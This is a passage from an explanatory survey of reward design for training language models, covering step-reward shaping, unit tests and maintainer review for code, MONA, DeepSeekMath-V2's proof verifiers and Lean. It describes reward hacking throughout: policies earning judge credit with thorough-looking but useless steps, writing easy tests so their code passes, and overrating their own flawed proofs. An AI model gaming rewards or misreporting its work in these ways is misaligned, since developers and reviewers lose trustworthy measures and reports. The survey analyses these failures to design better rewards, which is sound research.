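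Fine Cut made up 26 of the 81 test tasks and accounted for about 0.030 of the overall gain of 0.034. It is also the task whose outcome score comes entirely from a model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 60 percent of that score is based on judgments made without a reference edit. The two judges are different models from the same developer, so the agent may partly have learned to produce edits that Gemini models score highly. Where a program scored the results, fading raised the score for ordering shots by 0.052 but did not improve the choice of shots.

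The hacking took a different form from PURE's. Each turn's process credit depended only on that turn's own score, so the agent could not gain by collecting many approved turns. Presumably the judge gave high scores to turns that looked thorough, whether or not they helped the edit.

Fine Cut attempts averaged more than 60 turns under outcome-only training, about twice as many as attempts at the other tasks. That fits the idea that step scores help most when the outcome is many turns away. The schedule is harder to generalise, because a developer has to guess when the judge will stop being useful. Judging from this experiment, the developer should watch outcome scores, since the process reward gave no warning.

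### Step rewards that cancel out

All of these formulas change what the policy is trained to achieve, at least for a while. An older technique, potential-based shaping, adds step rewards without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. The technique needs a potential Φ, a number that estimates how promising each partial solution is. The extra reward for a step is the change in potential:

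$$F_t=\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})$$

Here s_t is the solution after step t, and the potential drops to zero when an attempt ends. (If later rewards are discounted, the first term is multiplied by the discount factor.) For an attempt with three steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+[0-\Phi(s_2)]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. Suppose a judge gives the pen problem on its own a potential of 0.6 and then scores three attempts.

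| Attempt | Potential after each step | Extra rewards | Sum of extras | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8; "£8" | 0.8, 0.9, 0 | +0.2, +0.1, −0.9 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 9; "£9" | 0.8, 0.3, 0 | +0.2, −0.5, −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| A plan; a longer plan; no answer | 0.9, 0.95, 0 | +0.3, +0.05, −0.95 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

Every attempt loses 0.6, so the right answer still beats the wrong ones by exactly 1. The third attempt gets undeserved credit from the judge by writing plans, as PURE's policies did, but it loses all of that credit when it ends. This works only if the potential also drops to zero for attempts that hit the length limit. Otherwise a policy could keep its gains by never finishing.

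Shaping has no effect if training uses only the total reward for each attempt, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and the −0.6 disappears. It does have an effect when training credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. The good subtraction then gets 0.1 − 0.9 + 1 = +0.2 and the bad one gets −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8. The outcome alone would have given them 1 and 0. The potential acts as a baseline for each step, much like PPO's critic. A good potential speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but neither changes the target. The advantages that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie analysed are a special case in which the potential is the expected final reward.

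None of the six studies' formulas has this form. A weighted sum can favour a policy that gets fewer answers right. In the logic puzzles, with λ at 0.8, a policy that solves 60 percent of problems with matching reasoning earns 0.6 on average, while one that solves 90 percent with non-matching reasoning earns 0.18. HERO scores every right answer above every wrong one in the same group, but its extra rewards don't cancel, and neither do ReNorm's. In *VeriGate*, step scores still influence the policy on any problem where all attempts fail.

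Fading comes closest, because the video agent trained on the outcome reward alone after update 30, and the best policy for that reward is unchanged. The agent may still keep habits from the first 30 updates, since the 1999 result and the fading schedule both concern the policy that training aims for, not the one a short run reaches.

### Whose judgment the formulas mixed in

None of the six studies had people rate the policy's steps or used a PRM trained on human step labels. Two compared steps with reference solutions, three used scores from learned models, and HERO had no step signal. Human involvement was most direct in PPR, where people filtered the judge's training examples.

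PURE's mix and Gan and colleagues' reward model both used human labels, but there too the policy trained against a network that had learned from the labels. An expert might notice redundant tool calls that a model judge rewards, and a higher or longer-lasting process weight would then be safe. But an expert can't rate every turn of every attempt, and a model trained on a sample of expert ratings could fail in the same ways as the judges here. These experiments therefore support limiting the influence of learned step scores, but they don't show how much weight an expert's own ratings should get.

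## Coding: tests that pass and code that reviewers accept

Software can test a program automatically, and on many projects an experienced programmer, the maintainer, reviews each change before merging it into the shared code. Reinforcement learning on code mostly uses the tests. Adding step rewards has improved results by a few points, usually with labels computed from the same tests. But a maintainer may still reject code that passes the tests.

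### What a test rewards

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The usual outcome reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

A weaker check tests only whether the code is valid. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) used this check as a reward for diffusion models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. A model rewarded only for correct syntax scored 7.3 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, apparently because it had learned to write valid code that did the wrong thing. A model rewarded based on the results of running its code scored even lower, at 3.6 percent, so these findings may not apply to ordinary language models.

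Developers can also give partial credit by rewarding the share of tests passed. Suppose a function must return True if a triangle with sides x, y and z has at least two equal sides, and False otherwise. Six of its ten tests use triangles with no equal sides.

| Program | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares all three pairs of sides | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
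| Forgets to compare x and z | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always returns False | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Compares all three pairs but lacks a bracket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a group contains only the last two programs, the all-or-nothing reward gives the policy no training signal. The pass rate gives an advantage of +1 to the useless program and −1 to the one that is a bracket away from correct. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that pass rates did not reliably beat the all-or-nothing reward across several base models and algorithms. The pass rate was a poor measure of how close a program was to fully correct, and partly correct programs in the same group could push the policy in opposite directions.

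### Scoring a program line by line

A step in a mathematical solution is usually a statement that is true or false. A line of code such as `count = 0` is an instruction, and whether it is right depends on the lines that follow. Larger units are also hard to rate, because one edit can touch several files and an agent's action may consist only of reading a file.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, labeled a line of code correct if at least one of 20 sampled continuations passed all the tests, which showed that the program could still be completed correctly. As in *Math-Shepherd*, the labels did not come from people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, had used similar labels only to rank finished programs, and gained less than a percentage point over a verifier trained on outcomes.

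Dai and colleagues trained a PRM on their labels and added its scores to the test reward:

$$R = R_{\text{tests}}+\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{PRM}(\text{line } t),\qquad \lambda=\begin{cases}0.25 & \text{if any test fails}\\ 0.025 & \text{if all tests pass}\end{cases}$$

T is the number of lines, and each score runs from about −1 to 1. A failing program therefore gets at most about 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, so high line scores can't make up for a failed test. Dividing by T removes the reward for padding a program with extra lines. The policy could still gain reward by writing comments, which are easier to get right than code, so the researchers gave comments a neutral label of 0.

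The baseline was PPO with the all-or-nothing test reward. The researchers used the PRM to supply step rewards, to initialize PPO's critic, or to do both. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B and for Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance model of similar size.

| Policy | Use of the PRM | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| | Critic | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
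| | Step rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| | Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Lite | None | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| | Critic | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| | Step rewards | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| | Both | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Step rewards alone helped Qwen solve about six more of LiveCodeBench's 612 problems and Doubao about four more. Using the PRM both ways increased the gains to about 16 problems for Qwen and 10 for Doubao. The gains came from programs longer than 100 tokens.

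The gains also depended on which labels the PRM learned from. With a PRM trained on all the collected data, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9 on LiveCodeBench, below the 28.2 it scored without a PRM. Two other selections of the data also gave scores below 28.2. The reported 29.8 came from training the PRM only on programs that failed but had a salvageable beginning. The researchers compared these options on LiveCodeBench itself, so the gain there is probably slightly overstated.

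*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) labels lines of code by altering or rewriting them and checking the results with a compiler and tests. *RM -RF* (2026) reports that this method clearly beat outcome-only training, especially on complex tasks. The 2025 paper itself claims less, listing the advantage over outcome supervision as something to study further.

### Steps in an agent's work

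Software agents work on whole repositories instead of single programs. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives zero reward to every action except the last. This crude scheme is a strong baseline. DeepSWE, an agent rewarded only for verified task completion, achieved leading results among open models, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

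Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, add step rewards from a language model that rates each action against a written rubric. They also score actions when they build examples for the agent to imitate. A stronger model proposes several next actions, and a program picks the one with the highest progress score:

$$S=\lambda_1\Delta_{\text{test}}+\lambda_2\Delta_{\text{scope}}+\lambda_3\Delta_{\text{patch}}+\lambda_4\Delta_{\text{info}}-\lambda_5 C_{\text{tok}}-\lambda_6 C_{\text{red}}$$

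The positive terms reward an action for improving the test results, moving towards the faulty code, resembling the hidden repair and revealing useful information. The negative terms penalise long actions and redundant ones, such as rereading a file. This scoring is possible because the researchers planted the bugs and know where the repair belongs, which nobody knows for a new bug in a real project.

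Han and colleagues report substantial gains on SWE-bench Verified for models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Their recipe changes the training examples, the rewards and the search at run time all at once, so the overall gain does not measure how much the rubric rewards contribute.

Two methods from September 2026 do not use a judge. *SWE-MILE* (2026) takes milestones from the task data and the software environment. It derives step rewards from a potential, as in the shaping technique described earlier, so an agent gains nothing by breaking code and then fixing it. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) copies the environment partway through an attempt, runs alternative actions from that point, and bases the credit for a step on the observed results of the other branches. Both methods still depend on the environment's checks being correct.

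### When correct code fails the tests

Dai and colleagues assumed that incorrect code would rarely pass several unit tests, so they saw less need to check the steps than in mathematics. Later audits of the tests cast doubt on this assumption and also found correct code that failed the tests.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from an issue that programmers had already fixed in a real project. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass hidden tests, some of which were written for the original fix. Three engineers checked each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

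OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a tool read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other function name failed.

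In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one original code change fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The task described only one, but the tests checked all three.

These were hard cases, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed. But 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16 percent of the full set of 500 is flawed.

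Rewarding a model for passing such tests would punish good solutions and favour lucky guesses or memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the fault they chose most often was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Rollout D in the pen problem is a similar case, because the check there also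 approves bad work.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Even sound tests can miss what a reviewer cares about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that models with high benchmark scores often write changes that maintainers would not accept. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the issue.

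The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the 47 human-written changes they also reviewed, all of which the projects had already merged. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact rejection rate is out of date, but the result shows that reviewers can reject a large share of the changes that pass tests.

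FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before the maintainers would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Some hybrid rewards use the same kind of gate, but FrontierCode's covers more than the tests.

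One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints what it should, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, the first line will be separated from the rest of the warning. The maintainer had specified that this problem must be fixed before the code could be accepted.

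Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43 percent more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. If an issue reports a bug that also exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 on version 1.1, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, fell from 44.2 to 17.7. The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89 percent more lines on average, so stricter review can't account for the whole drop.

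Maintainers wrote these criteria but do not grade the solutions. Programs check what they can, and a language model judges qualities such as readability in each change. Another model adapts the tests to the names a solution uses, which would prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. To find weaknesses in the grading, the task authors tried to get passing scores with deliberately bad solutions and wrote valid alternatives to see if they would fail. Lu and colleagues report 81 percent fewer misclassifications than on SWE-Bench Pro, but this is the company's own comparison. Training a policy against the graders would also test them for loopholes much harder than the task authors did.

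### When the model writes its own tests

When good tests don't exist, a developer might have the model write them. Farquhar and colleagues studied this case in the programming experiment described earlier. The policy, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then a program to pass them.

A judge gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. Let q be the average of these ratings and c the share of tests that the program passes. Leaving out small penalties for format and length, the credit for writing the tests is

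$$\text{ordinary reinforcement learning: } 0.1q+c,\qquad \text{MONA: } 0.1q$$

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. "Myopic" means that training gives a step no credit for later rewards. "Non-myopic approval" means that the foresight comes instead from a judge's view of how useful the step will be. In both versions, the program earns c. The experiment therefore compares training in which the earlier step gets credit for the later rewards for results with training in which it doesn't. It does not compare approval with results as rewards, since both versions had both.

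The triangle problem shows the difference. Suppose the policy can write varied tests and then a program that doesn't check one pair of sides. Or it can write ten tests that all use triangles with no equal sides, and then a program that always returns False. The last column uses ten proper tests, half of them on triangles with two equal sides.

| Tests written | q | c | Ordinary credit | MONA credit | Proper tests passed |
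|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9 of 10 |
| All with no equal sides | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 5 of 10 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they make the next reward easier to get. MONA does not favour easy tests, but it does not favour varied ones either, because the judge was designed to rate only validity and correctness, not coverage. Presumably the policy kept writing fairly varied tests, as it had before training, and its programs were better as a result.

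The expert was another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same model that the researchers were training. The result is encouraging because the expert did not need to be better than the model in training or to recognise the hack. But the setting was artificial, because the researchers told the model in training that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, so that training would have something to improve.

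MONA does nothing against hacks that take a single step, such as a program that simply returns the expected outputs.

MONA can also reduce performance somewhat, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the judge scores each action by how well an expert would do from there on, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. It may still miss the best plan. In the two-room example from the 2025 theory paper, an expert who always takes the worse option would value room b at 0 and room c at 1/2. The policy would enter room c and take the reward of 2/3, which is more than the expert ever gets, but never get the reward of 1 in room b.

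Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still notice and fix. They thought it most useful where nobody can evaluate the results reliably.

### The price of a reviewer

Expert review adds most where tests cannot determine which solution is better, as with the two ways of printing a warning. But it takes a lot of time. Each FrontierCode task took a maintainer more than 40 hours, so the 150 tasks in the first version took more than 6,000 hours, about as long as the estimated labelling time for all 75,000 solutions in PRM800K. At that rate, writing criteria for the roughly 30,000 coding problems in Dai and colleagues' training data would take about 1.2 million hours.

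Rating the attempts themselves takes no less work. At five minutes each, reviewing as many attempts as R1-Zero made in training would take more than 400,000 hours, and carefully reviewing a change to a large project takes longer than five minutes.

Checking the tests takes far less work, because it happens once per task, however many attempts the policy makes. The SWE-Bench Pro audit found 249 broken tasks using 1,430 reviews, five for each flagged task. Checking tests is probably the best first use of an expert's time when training on code. It can keep the reward from penalizing correct programs or passing incomplete ones, and it doesn't add a learned judge that the policy could exploit.

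Better tests still won't catch everything a maintainer would object to. To reward maintainable code, a developer will need a model to apply the experts' criteria at scale and people to keep checking its ratings as the policy changes.

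## DeepSeekMath-V2: expert grades for proofs without a checkable answer

DeepSeek built a system of roughly this kind for mathematical proofs and published it in November 2025 as *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Experts graded a sample of proofs, one model learned to grade like the experts, and another learned to write proofs that the first graded highly. DeepSeek had earlier rejected process reward models as too easy to hack. The new system also relies on a learned judge, but this judge grades whole proofs and gives written reasons.

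### Why an answer check fails for proofs

A proof problem states its conclusion in advance. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. A bad attempt might say that an odd number has the form 2k + 1, so the sum is

$$(2k+1)+(2k+1)=4k+2=2(2k+1),$$

which is even. The algebra is right, but the attempt uses the same k for both numbers, so it covers 3 + 3 and not 3 + 5. A correct proof needs a second letter and arrives at 2(k + m + 1). Both attempts end with the words "so the sum is even", and a program that compared only the endings would pass both.

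Some competition problems ask for a number as well as a proof. Checking the number catches some failures, but it still passes a bad argument that reaches the right number, as in rollout D of the pen problem. DeepSeek also found that models trained on final answers judged proofs poorly and often accepted ones with obvious logical flaws. Research problems are even harder to check. OpenAI tested an internal model on ten of them and says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

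### Training a verifier on expert grades

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads and problems from after 2010 that explicitly require proofs. One of its existing models wrote the proofs. The model's first drafts tended to be short and contain many errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds.

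Experts then graded a random sample. A proof earned 1 if it was complete and justified every step clearly, 0.5 if its logic was sound overall but it had small errors or missing details, and 0 if it had a fatal error or a severe gap. Under the rubric, a proof that relies on a published result must also prove that result.

DeepSeek doesn't report how many proofs the experts graded or how often two experts agreed. The agreement rate would be useful to know, since DeepMind's annotators often disagreed about whether the reasoning in much easier solutions was sound.

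The next step was to train a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. It sees no reference solution, because an open problem wouldn't have one. If s is the expert's grade and s′ the verifier's score, the reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}},\qquad R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

R_format is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that follows the layout but scores a proof 0.5 when the expert gave it 0 earns 0.5.

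### Invented faults

This reward doesn't depend on the written analysis. An expert would probably give the odd-number proof 0. A verifier that also gave it 0 would earn the full reward, even if its analysis wrongly claimed that 4k + 2 is not even and missed the actual error, the repeated k. Such an analysis is useless for improving the proof, because the writer would try to fix a step that is already correct.

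DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, which means checking the verifier's analysis. Experts graded a set of analyses, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are real. It gets 1 if they are all real, unless it is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the faults, in which case it gets 0.5. The meta-verifier's grade, R_meta, then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

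$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table applies both versions of the reward to the odd-number proof, assuming that the expert gave it 0 and that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Faults reported | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same k for both numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same k, and 4k + 2 is not even | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
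| 4k + 2 is not even | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the analysis gets full marks from the meta-verifier even though it misses an obvious error. The meta-verifier's rubric deliberately covers only the faults that an analysis reports, so the comparison with the expert's grade has to catch any that it leaves out.

With the extra factor, the average quality grade of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Since grades can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, an average of 0.85 means 15 to 30 percent of the analyses lost marks, and an average of 0.96 means 4 to 8 percent did.

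However, these scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get higher scores from it. Earlier experiments showed that a policy can raise a learned judge's scores without doing better work, so expert grades from before and after the training would have been more convincing. The verifier did remain as accurate as before at predicting the experts' grades for proofs.

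### A reward for admitting failure

DeepSeek then trained a proof generator, starting from a copy of the verifier. When the researchers asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. So they rewarded the assessment too:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

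R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and R_Z is the reward for the generator's self-assessment. R_Z depends on how close the generator's score for its proof is to the verifier's, and on whether the faults listed in the self-assessment are real. The table assumes that the format is correct and that the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

| Proof | Generator's own score | Proof part | Assessment part | Reward |
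|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Small errors | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Small errors | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Worthless | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Worthless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless and 0 if the generator rates it as perfect. Fixing a fault brings a higher reward than reporting it, which encourages the generator to look for faults before it finishes.

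On hard problems, the assessment part of the reward can have more effect than its weight implies, because DeepSeek trained with GRPO. If all four proofs attempted for a problem are worthless and only two are honestly assessed as such, the rewards are 0.24, 0.24, 0 and 0. Normalisation gives the two attempts with honest assessments an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the generator can learn from problems it never solves. But the advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training also reinforces the bad proof that comes before the honest assessment.

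The formula doesn't reward doubt very precisely either. Suppose a proof has a 60 percent chance of being perfect and a 40 percent chance of being worthless. Scoring it 1 earns an average of 0.144 for the assessment, scoring it 0.5 earns at most 0.12, and scoring it 0 earns at most 0.096. The generator therefore gets the highest average reward by scoring the proof 1, even though that score will be wrong 40 percent of the time.

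### How automatic labels replaced the experts

DeepSeek repeated the cycle several times, improving the verifier and then the generator. As the proofs got better, their errors became subtler, so each new round of grading took experts longer. At first, the researchers helped the experts by running the verifier several times on each proof and showing them the possible faults it reported. Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and the meta-verifier had also learned to do this.

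So they automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

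A hypothetical example shows why both the verifier and the meta-verifier are necessary. If one analysis has a 20 percent chance of finding a subtle error, 16 analyses have a 97 percent chance of finding it at least once. But if each analysis also has a 5 percent chance of reporting a fault in a sound proof, 56 percent of sound proofs will be wrongly faulted at least once. A meta-verifier that rejects nine in ten of these false reports reduces that to 8 percent, and requiring more than one valid analysis lowers it further.

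*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) independently supports letting a few objections outweigh many approvals. Taking a majority vote among checks barely improved a model's grading, while rejecting a proof as soon as any check found an error improved it steadily. The best version of this method checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters. On 1,000 olympiad-level solutions graded by people, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66 to 82 percent, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92 to 85 percent.

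In the last two rounds of DeepSeek's training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. DeepSeek says the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgment in quality checks, but gives no figures.

Experts still influenced those rounds indirectly, because the verifier and the meta-verifier had both learned from their grades and the rubrics still defined what a good proof was. But the last rounds had no routine way to correct errors the models shared. If every analysis misses a fault, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept such proofs. The generator starts as a copy of the verifier, and each later verifier starts from a model trained on both tasks, so the models seem likely to miss the same faults. A small sample of fresh expert grades in each round would be a cheap way to look for these faults.

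Expert grades contain errors too. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had given full marks but GPT-5, using their method, had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine proofs and a minor error in another nine, and its objections to the other two were baseless. With Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. So an expert's grade is a good target for a weak verifier, but training a strong one to match every grade may teach it to overlook real mistakes.

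### Which results did experts grade?

DeepSeek used expert grades for the best-known results and its own verifier for the rest. In the table, IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad, CMO is China's national olympiad, and the Putnam is a North American competition for undergraduates.

| Test | Problems | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 6 | Experts | 5 solved |
| CMO 2024 | 6 | Experts | 4 solved, 1 partly |
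| Putnam 2024 | 12 | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | Experts | Ahead of DeepMind's DeepThink on the easier half |
| Chinese league-level problems | 91 | DeepSeek's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas |
| IMO shortlist 2024 | 31 | DeepSeek's verifier | Better proofs after repeated revision |

The expert-graded results are strong. Solving five of the six problems was a gold-medal performance at the IMO, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The results also required a very large search. For each contest problem, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, 4,096 in all, before revising any. It could then make 512 revisions per round for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 checks. DeepSeek reports that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks and that the model usually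 identified the real faults in its failed proofs. This is better evidence for the verifier than the rise to 0.96, though it comes from only 24 contest problems.

The results graded by the verifier deserve less weight. DeepSeek trained its generator to score highly with verifiers of this kind, but GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training, so the comparison favours DeepSeek. The verifier's grades also came from a majority vote, with eight analyses per proof on the league-level problems. If each analysis independently had the 20 percent chance of catching a subtle error that I assumed above, a majority of the eight would catch it about 1 percent of the time.

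DeepSeek didn't run a control with outcome rewards only. It could have trained the same model on competition problems with numerical answers, rewarding only the answers, and had the same experts grade its proofs. The results therefore show that training with learned grades can produce a very good proof writer, but not how much of its ability came from those grades. DeepSeek also doesn't report how a generator performs when trained without meta-verification or the reward for honesty.

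### When a program checks every step

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that formal proofs like these break each line of an argument into steps basic enough for a program to verify. Lean would reject rollout D at 4 × 3 = 14. It would also reject the odd-number proof, which assumes without justification that the two numbers share the same k.

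Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the process and outcome signals coincide. A policy can't earn the reward by reaching the right conclusion through a wrong step, so there would be no trace error to measure. A reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection still doesn't identify which step made a proof fail, but Lean also reports where the failure occurs, and a developer could use that as a step reward without paying anyone to label steps.

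Formal systems were already competitive with DeepSeek's approach in 2025, when Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six IMO problems. Their main obstacle was translating ordinary mathematics into formal code, which has become much easier. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

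Lean can now establish that a proof is correct without an expert grading each step, as it did for OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The 1991 conjecture says roughly that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and a Lean version the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

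Someone has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. If a careless translation of the odd-number problem said only that an odd number added to *itself* is even, Lean would correctly accept the bad proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined an earlier OpenAI release covering 372 open problems. The release included complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

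A certificate may also cover only part of a result. In December 2026, Lean successfully checked OpenAI's construction of a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The accompanying papers claim that infinitely many such spaces exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that this claim is broader than the one Lean checked.

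Still, a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. One paper in the October release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines, which an expert can check carefully. As with unit tests for code, checking the statement is probably a better use of expert time than grading attempts.

Lean doesn't check whether a proof is readable or enlightening either, while DeepSeek's rubric at least includes clear steps as a criterion. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of one result in OpenAI's collection. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the new proof is correct, partly because of a reported Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have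 to turn into understanding.

Lean also can't check whether a theorem was worth proving. It would accept a proof that 317 × 43 = 13,631 just as it would accept the proof of local smoothing, so a policy rewarded for each accepted theorem would get the most reward by proving easy ones. Local smoothing matters because it implies two other central conjectures and because mathematicians had wanted an answer for 35 years. Leech and colleagues had to assess the October results separately for significance, originality and whether they make further work possible, since a Lean certificate doesn't cover any of these.

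## Models trained to judge research ideas

Choosing which theorem to prove or which experiment to run takes research judgment, the ability to tell which ideas will turn out to be worthwhile, which researchers often call research taste. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models to develop this ability. It has no answer key, so the groups instead used citation counts, peer reviews, journal rankings, the contents of published papers, individual researchers' ratings and the results of experiments. The systems differ in the source of the reward, but all of them score a whole idea or plan at once.

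### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used by far the most data in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They took 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30 percent of the larger count. That left 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them in physics.

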